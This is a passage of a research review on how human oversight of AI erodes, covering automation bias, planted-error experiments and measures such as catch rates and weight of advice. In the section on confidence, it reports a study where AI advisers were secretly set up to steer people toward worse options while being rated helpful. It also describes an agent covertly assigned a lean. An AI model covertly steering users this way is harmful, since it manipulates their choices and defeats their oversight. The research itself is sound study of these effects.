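# How human oversight of AI weakens: experiments on expertise, framing, pressure and trust

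## What human oversight is for, and how automation bias was discovered

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can inspect an AI system's output or actions and change or stop them. Doctors oversee tools that read scans, loan officers oversee credit scores, and programmers oversee software that writes code. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and many organisations treat it as their last protection against a system's mistakes. Much of what researchers know about how well people do this comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field began studying the problem decades ago in control rooms and cockpits.

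Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a hospital tool that examines head scans for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides what to do. Suppose the tool gives a low probability and the radiologist signs the scan off as clear. The hospital's records would show that a qualified person approved the result, but not whether that person would have found a bleed that the tool had missed. Researchers who study oversight ask when the human reviewer still changes the result, and what weakens that influence.

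Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. At a minimum, the person has to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Catching individual wrong outputs is harder. The hardest goal is for the person and system together to do better than either would alone, because the person must also leave correct outputs unchanged. An overseer who rejected every output would catch every error, but the hospital would get no benefit from the tool.

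The overseer is the person who checks the system's output, such as the radiologist in this example, a pilot or a programmer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when the radiologist reads the score and then only glances at the images. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the tool flags a bleed that is not there and the radiologist orders treatment because of the flag. An *omission error* is missing a problem, such as a real bleed, because the system did not flag it.

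*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. A radiologist who has seen a year of accurate scores may stop checking the low-scoring scans carefully. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the system will do its job. It doesn't always match behaviour, since people sometimes follow a system they say they doubt. *Over-reliance* is the behaviour of accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is the behaviour of rejecting AI output that is right. A radiologist who dismisses a true alarm after a week of false ones is under-relying.

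### Bainbridge and the tasks that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, where computers had taken over routine control. Bainbridge argued that designers automate everything they can when they regard the operator as unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

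Taking over by hand requires a sense of timing that fades without use, so an experienced operator may lose that skill after years of watching a screen. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual to control. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge less well when they rarely use it. Operators must also know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have time to do this. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

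Even just monitoring an automated system is difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because a company installs the computer for making better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are good.

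Based on this diagnosis, the paper recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

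This argument includes few measurements. It explains why a person might be unable to rescue a failing system, but not what happens when evidence that the machine is wrong is on the same screen and takes no rare skill to read.

### The cockpit experiments

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, tested that situation. For *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper, they and their colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated routes with automation failures built in. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the flight ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and at one point the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other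 indicators would also reveal a fire. No other indicator supported the alert, but all of the pilots shut down the working engine.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, so they knew the rule but had not applied it. Many also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared, which Mosier and colleagues named phantom memory. In a 2001 study of two-person crews by members of the same group, two crews left the engine running, and those crews correctly reported that nothing else had indicated a fire. An organisation that asks its overseers whether they checked may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

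A false alarm can mislead only people who have an alarm, so it is hard to compare them fairly with people who don't. Aviation Today also described an experiment in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment. Omission errors allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can show the same events to people with and without an aid and count how many each group misses.

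*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes that test. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events or prompts. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six directives that conflicted with the instruments.

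| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid missed almost nothing, so the events were easy to notice. The scoring was also lenient, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. If each miss had meant a fire or a collision, the higher total would have mattered little. The average score can therefore rise even when people do less of the checking they are there to do.

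The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so too much faith in it does not explain their errors. The aid was right 94 percent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving directives, but the students put the figures at about 81 and 82 percent. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), while those who thought wrong directives were more frequent made fewer errors. These findings rely on questionnaires that 39 students answered afterward, so they cannot establish causation.

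Skitka reports a further experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received ordinary instructions, some were ordered to verify every directive, and some were given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each directive. Neither the partner, the order nor the on-screen reminder measurably reduced errors, although a second person and a warning label are the first safeguards most organisations would think of. The explanation reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary instructions to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. Even the best-instructed group therefore followed about 43 percent of the wrong directives. Each partner also had multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have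 missed a small benefit.

### Complacency and bias as matters of attention

The experiments left open whether people failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked at it and gave it too little weight. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an answer in a 2010 review in *Human Factors*. Until then, researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor machines and automation bias in people who take advice from machines. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

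On their account, complacency appears when several tasks compete and the person shifts attention from the task the machine is handling to those nobody else will do. Skitka's students, busy with a joystick, fit this description well. Parasuraman had helped to establish the effect in a 1993 experiment that compared aids of constant and variable reliability. In automation bias, the aid's message is the most prominent thing on the display and draws attention away from everything that might contradict it.

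People can still miss an error when they look in the right place. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and co-workers, people who rejected a wrong automated diagnosis had spent longer on the information that exposed it than people who followed it. Manzey suspected that those who followed it had looked at the contrary data without absorbing it. That would also explain the phantom memories.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The last conclusion is somewhat stronger than Skitka's results support, because one kind of instruction reduced one kind of error.

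Neville Moray and two colleagues argued in 2000 that people should check a system only about as often as its reliability warrants. By that standard, much so-called complacency is sensible, and researchers cannot infer complacency merely from seeing someone check less often. But for extremely reliable systems, the rule would permit almost no monitoring, so an overseer could reasonably have stopped checking by the time a rare failure occurs.

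### What language models and agents changed

The aids in these experiments produced short messages, such as a fire warning or an instruction to press a button. The overseer had other instruments that could show whether a message was correct. Much of this no longer holds for large language models, which generate text, and AI agents, which use such models to carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the differences.

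One difference is that the advice now comes with reasons. The false fire alert came with no explanation, whereas a language model can give a fluent explanation and a list of citations for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Someone checking an answer will probably read the explanation first, but the model that made the error also wrote the explanation.

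People also have more to check. A student in Skitka's laboratory faced one directive at a time, while an agent may hand over a finished report or a large body of code, along with a record of its intermediate steps that it produced faster than anyone could read. Many agents also pause to ask for permission, and users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which developers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also cannot safely assume that an agent that did the hard parts well did the easy parts well. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", with excellent work on some difficult tasks and failures on simpler ones.

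Many of the judgments that people now share with AI have no single correct answer to check against. Competent lawyers may advise the same client differently, and sensible engineers may choose different designs. When several options are defensible, the one that an agent favours is its *lean*. If a person follows the lean but would have chosen otherwise without the agent, the agent has in effect made the decision. A count of errors will miss this, because following the lean is neither a commission error nor an omission error.

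Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that prolonged use of AI weakens the critical thinking and subject knowledge that checking requires. Their article is a position paper, and part of its evidence on agents comes from programmers' reports about their own work. The claim is plausible given Bainbridge's reasoning, but it needs support from studies that follow the same people over time.

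*Erosion* of oversight means that a person keeps the same formal authority but has less actual influence over the result. In the third year, the radiologist may have the same login and the same right to overrule the tool as in the first month, but use that right much less well. Some oversight is ineffective from the start. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Erosion can happen even when people have the means, because they are short of time, the advice is persuasively worded, or the system has been right for months. The sign of erosion is that the overseer lets through a wrong output they would have stopped in better conditions or, where no answer is wrong, chooses the option the agent's output favours when their own judgment would have led to a different choice. Fewer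 corrections do not prove erosion, since the tool may simply have improved.

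## How experiments measure an overseer's influence

Ordinary workplace records do not show which of an AI system's outputs were wrong, so researchers measure an overseer's influence by deciding in advance what AI advice each person will see. They then compare the person's decision with a known right answer, with a judgment the same person made without the AI, or with the decisions of people who saw different advice.

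### Planted errors

*Planted errors* are mistakes that researchers or auditors deliberately put into AI output to test whether the overseer catches them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, its code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

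In one silent defect, a function that added up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and a refund of the same size would, since the balance should then be zero.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of correct AI outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. An experiment needs correct outputs as well as planted errors, because an overseer who rejected every output would have a perfect catch rate.

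Suppose an AI tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The overseer corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers, a catch rate of 40 percent, and changes 4 of the 80 right answers to wrong ones, a false override rate of 5 percent.

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer keeps the answer | 76 right | 12 wrong |
| Overseer changes the answer | 4 wrong | 8 right |

Together, the overseer and the AI get 84 answers right, four more than the AI alone. If the AI gets worse and answers only 50 of 100 questions correctly, but the overseer still corrects the same share of its errors and spoils the same share of its right answers, the overseer corrects 20 errors and spoils an average of 2.5 right answers. The team then scores 67.5. The overseer now adds 17.5 points to the AI's score instead of four, but a person who would have scored 75 without any AI would do better working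 alone.

In general, the team's score is *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*h*, where *r* is the share of AI outputs that are right, *h* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. With the rates in the example, the team does worse than the unassisted person when the AI is right less than about 64 percent of the time. It does worse than the AI alone when the AI is right more than about 89 percent of the time, because the person then spoils more right answers than they correct wrong ones. A team's score can therefore change a lot even if the person checks just as well.

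The choice of errors also affects the result. Dissanayake and colleagues did not anticipate from their pilot sessions how much their silent defects would vary in difficulty. Participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another, so a catch rate is specific to the people and errors tested.

### Sensitivity and reluctance to override

A catch rate can fall for two reasons. The overseer may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or may tell them apart as well as ever but need more convincing before overruling the AI. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. Applied to oversight, it counts the override of a wrong output as a hit and the override of a right output as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the person tells the outputs apart:

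*d'* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant the person is to override:

*c* = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of one half gives 0, and smaller shares give negative values. In the example, the hit rate of 0.40 gives −0.25 and the false alarm rate of 0.05 gives −1.64. Sensitivity (*d'*) is therefore about 1.4 and the criterion (*c*) about 0.95. Someone with a *d'* of 0 would override right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive *c* means the person tends to leave the AI's answer alone.

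Another overseer with the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0 would be more suspicious, catching about 76 percent of errors and spoiling about 24 percent of right answers.

| AI right, of 100 | Team score, reluctant overseer (*c* = 0.95) | Team score, suspicious overseer (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92.3 | 75.7 |
| 80 | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| 50 | 67.5 | 75.7 |

The suspicious overseer catches nearly twice as many errors, but this helps only when the tool is bad. Reluctance to flag errors is reasonable when the tool is reliable, but does harm if the tool fails and nobody notices. An overseer with low sensitivity needs more time, knowledge or evidence, while one who is too reluctant may only need to be told that the tool has got worse.

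These formulas assume that the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs. They break down when someone catches all of the errors or none, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually add half a case to the counts to avoid this. When there are more than two possible answers, an overseer can also reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one, so catching an error no longer guarantees correcting it. Small samples make either method of scoring imprecise. If someone catches eight errors out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to about 60 percent.

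### Judging alone, then with the AI

When an overseer misses a planted error, the AI may have misled them, or the case may have been too hard. To tell these apart, researchers need an *unassisted baseline*, a measure of how well the same people do the same task without the AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, when their first answers should have faded from memory, they judged the images again and saw an AI's estimates. The researchers compared the two judgments to find cases in which an expert gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice. Medical researchers call this accepting a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7 percent and cite earlier medical studies that found 6 to 11 percent.

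Such figures depend a lot on what researchers divide by. In the worked example, suppose the overseer alone would have been right on 15 of the 20 questions that the AI got wrong. With the AI they got only 8 of these right, so they gave up 7 right judgments. That is 7 percent of all 100 questions, but 47 percent of the 15 where wrong advice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. A low overall rate may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong.

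People sometimes change their answers when they judge the same image twice without AI, so some of the reversals would have happened anyway. A control group that did both rounds without AI would show how many. In Rosbach's experiment, the round with AI always came second, so practice may have improved the later estimates.

Researchers can avoid the long gap by having people commit to an answer and revise it moments later, when the AI's answer appears. But *cognitive forcing*, a proposed remedy for over-reliance, also makes people commit to their own judgment first, so measuring influence this way may change how people use the advice.

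*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and judged each case only once. Each clinician received AI advice on every case except one, chosen at random. Together, the unaided answers provide a baseline for the group, but one case per person is too few to show how any individual changed. The researchers also used the unaided answers to simulate how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI.

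### How far advice moves an estimate

Counting right and wrong answers misses partial influence. A pathologist who first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway. Researchers who study advice-taking express this as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Here the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it. If the pathologist had lowered the estimate to 35, the weight would be −0.25. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which the average was about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI.

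A high weight can be reasonable. Moving halfway toward the advice is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and moving further makes sense if the adviser is known to be much more accurate. The formula measures how far someone moved but not whether the new estimate was better.

The weight is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, a small change produces a large weight. For example, a pathologist who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3. Many researchers replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides the people who distrusted the AI and those who overshot its advice.

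An alternative formula divides how far the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores direction, so the pathologist who went from 40 to 35 would score 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards the AI. Rosbach and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice. The advice had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate.

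### Choices with no wrong answer

Catch rates can be calculated only when there is a right answer, so they cannot measure an agent's influence over choices that have none. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin wanted to measure that influence in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They had 50 specialists in causal analysis evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic makes Claude Code and employs two of the three researchers. Each specialist had to make four analytical choices and a final recommendation. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

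In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions required the agent to argue for that option honestly, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know that the agent had been assigned an option to favor.

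The effect of the lean is the share of people who choose option A when the agent favours A, minus the share who choose A when it favours B. Participants followed the lean on 86 percent of the analytical choices. If they followed it equally often in both directions, 86 percent chose A under an A-lean and 14 percent chose A under a B-lean, an effect of 72 percentage points. People who ignored the agent would still match its lean about half the time by chance, but the effect would be zero.

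If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, 72 points means that the coin flip determined 72 percent of the choices. In the other 28 percent, the person would have chosen the same option under either lean. Half of those choices matched the lean by chance, so 86 percent of all choices matched it.

In ordinary work, 86 percent agreement might only mean that the expert and the agent had learned the same methods, but the coin flip rules this out. It doesn't show whether people were persuaded by a good argument or went along because they did not much care, and it cannot show that following the lean did any harm. Because the agent took a side in both groups, the comparison also doesn't show what people would have chosen alone. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the plan is weaker evidence than usual that they fixed their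 measures before seeing any data. But a 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on fine details of the analysis.

### The same advice under another label

Researchers can also keep the advice identical and change only what people learn about it. One group might read that a treatment recommendation comes from an AI system, while another reads that it comes from a senior doctor. If researchers assign the labels at random, any systematic difference in how often the groups follow the recommendation comes from the label. In a similar experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers manipulated the listing prices that estate agents saw, and the prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates.

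A label experiment needs to include both right and wrong advice under each label. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people who follow a recommendation less often when it is labeled as an AI's are sensibly careful or needlessly dismissive. Suppose the AI label raised the catch rate from 40 to 60 percent and the false override rate from 5 to 13 percent. Sensitivity would still be about 1.4, so the label would have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The design also works only if participants notice and believe the label.

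### Changing the AI's reliability midway

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react when a system that has worked well begins to fail, which none of the designs above shows. Its 48 participants, physicians and final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then simulated a failure in which it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others classified each recording first and could then revise their answer, so their first answers provided an unassisted baseline throughout.

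Because the blocks always came in the same order, a lower score at the end might just reflect tiredness without the baseline for comparison. The unassisted scores did not fall significantly, which makes tiredness an unlikely explanation for the decline in assisted scores. In the last block, however, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors.

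The small blocks limit what the measures can show. In the first block, the AI made only one error, so each person had only one chance to catch an error. In the last block, the AI gave no correct answers to override, so the false override rate can't be calculated.

An experiment in which a system deteriorates over 40 recordings also compresses into one sitting a change that might take months in a hospital. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. They define four effects that a trial could measure. Suppose that doctors who have never had a tool get 75 percent of diagnoses right. With the tool, they get 84 percent right on the first day and 78 percent after a year. If they then lose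 it, they get 70 percent right.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First day with the tool, against never having had it | +9 points |
| Habituation | A year with the tool, against the first day with it | −6 points |
| Global | A year with the tool, against never having had it | +3 points |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after a year, against never having had it | −5 points |

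The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a small benefit, but not that two-thirds of the initial gain had disappeared or that the doctors had become worse at working alone.

Some trials randomly show or hide the AI's advice for each case. A doctor who judges one patient without advice may have had it for the previous patient, so the cases without AI come from people it has already influenced. Because the advice is sometimes hidden, the people who judge cases with AI have also used it less than they would in normal work. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically that this design gives biased estimates if automation bias grows, people tire of alerts, or they gradually learn when to trust the tool.

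The proposed design gives some people the tool throughout and others no tool, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. This removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise. The formulas cover single recommendations from an algorithm that stays fixed during the trial. They do not carry over directly to language models, though the same concerns apply.

### Why confidence and activity are poor substitutes

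It is easier for an organisation to record how sure its reviewers feel, how much they click and how often they approve than to run a controlled trial. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that an organisation relying on such records can confuse. *Perceived oversight* is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests. *Effective oversight* means that the checking found and fixed the planted defect.

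The researchers measured all three on the same tasks. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated tasks in which they failed to fix a silent defect. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. When participants felt they had been more thorough than usual, they generally had checked more and were more likely to have caught the defect. But participants who generally rated themselves highly were not reliably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ratings, so a manager could not use the ratings to compare reviewers.

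Activity was also a poor guide to whether participants would fix a defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but they fixed only 28 of the defects. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish those who fixed a defect from those who didn't. Those who fixed one spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a company that counted keystrokes could mistake effective checking for idleness.

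Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Across all participants, their eyes paused on fewer points per minute in successful tasks. But among people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, their eyes paused on more points per minute in the successful task. Heart and breathing data showed no reliable difference. Time spent was the clearest sign of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so requiring a minimum review time might not help people catch many more defects.

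Approval rates have a simpler defect, which is that they don't show whether the overseer changed the right outputs. The overseer in the worked example approved 88 of the 100 outputs. With the same approval rate, the team score would be 92 if all 12 changed outputs had been wrong, and 68 if all 12 had been right.

Asking people whether the AI influenced or helped them doesn't solve the problem. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, but more than three-quarters of participants called them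 helpful. The estate agents who saw manipulated prices largely denied that the prices had influenced them, whereas the students admitted it.

### Low stakes, frequent errors and suspicion

Even a well-designed experiment may not predict what happens at work. Many researchers recruit crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. A crowdworker who approves the wrong diagnosis for a fictional patient harms nobody, and often earns more per hour by finishing quickly. Laboratory volunteers can feel equally detached. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need as much effort. Participants like these may accept advice they would check if a real patient or customer depended on it.

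Errors are also far more frequent in experiments than in most tools that organisations would keep using. Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, and the AI in Schlicker's study was wrong on 20 of its 40 recordings. Researchers make errors this frequent for a practical reason: if a tool were wrong 1 percent of the time, each participant would have to review about 2,000 outputs to see 20 errors. But frequent errors keep people alert, so an overseer who catches half of them in an afternoon may catch a much smaller share when one appears every few weeks.

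People who know they are in an experiment may also start looking for a trick. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through. One participant who had failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards, so better performance in the second half may partly reflect suspicion of the researchers. Herdağdelen and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling participants about the lean, although participants still knew they were in a study.

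Low stakes probably make catch rates lower than they would be at work, while frequent errors and suspicion probably make them higher, and these distortions may not cancel out. A difference between two randomly assigned groups is more trustworthy than either group's catch rate, because both groups work under the same artificial conditions. But the difference might be larger or smaller among professionals who rarely see an error and are held responsible for the ones they miss.

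## Does expertise protect? Planted-error experiments with professionals

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. Their conclusion leaves open how much expertise reduces the bias, which matters to any organisation that relies on its most experienced staff to catch the AI's errors.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists also saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested for each mammogram. There was no such system, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves.

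The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group and reports that the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied score, AI right 70% of the time | Implied score, AI right 95% of the time |
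|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The last two columns show what each group would score with an AI as unreliable as the one in the last 40 cases and with a much better AI, assuming the radiologists' own rates stayed the same.

When the AI was right, the groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would see hardly any benefit from experience. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half. They were also less swayed by suggestions that were too high, averaging 1.2 on a measure of this effect, compared with 4.0 for the inexperienced radiologists.

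Experience did little to keep radiologists from rejecting correct suggestions. Even the very experienced group gave the wrong category in about 18 percent of the cases where the AI's suggestion was right, so with the better AI every group would score below the AI alone. In practice, radiologists would probably overrule a better tool less often, which would raise their scores but might also mean they catch a smaller share of its errors.

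The ten correct suggestions at the start make some of the deference reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate a success rate from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the count. After ten successes out of ten, it gives 11/12, or about 92 percent. A radiologist who had agreed with the first ten suggestions could sensibly have expected the next one to be right, although the true rate was about to fall to 70 percent. This resembles a hospital introducing a tool that works well for the first few weeks. But the experiment measured how people respond to a system that has just performed well, and they might have been more careful with one that had no record.

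In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Simulating the AI lets researchers show every radiologist the same errors, but these may not resemble the errors of a real system. Radiologists will catch fewer of a real system's errors if it fails mainly on faint cancers that they also find difficult, and more if its mistakes are absurd.

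The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure their accuracy without suggestions. The very experienced group scored 82.3 percent with correct suggestions, which probably helped them in some cases. Their fall to 45.5 percent with wrong suggestions therefore probably overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy.

A more recent study has such a baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking experiment that Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten professionals who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without a commercial AI's prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. These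 were omission errors on cancers that many of the readers could find unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' eyes also paused less often and for less time on those cases, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that attention is central to automation bias. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

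Neither experiment shows that radiologists perform worse overall with AI. In 2025, RSNA reported on a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an approved AI tool. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, the paper on the study, reports that they had 4 to 32 years of experience. They distinguished women with cancer from women without it more accurately with the AI. As with Skitka's students, average performance can improve even if people do worse on the cases where the aid fails.

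### Physicians trained to question a language model

A radiologist who follows a wrong category from an AI might do better after learning how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

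Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary medical resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored each physician's possible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and proposed next steps.

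| Average score | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
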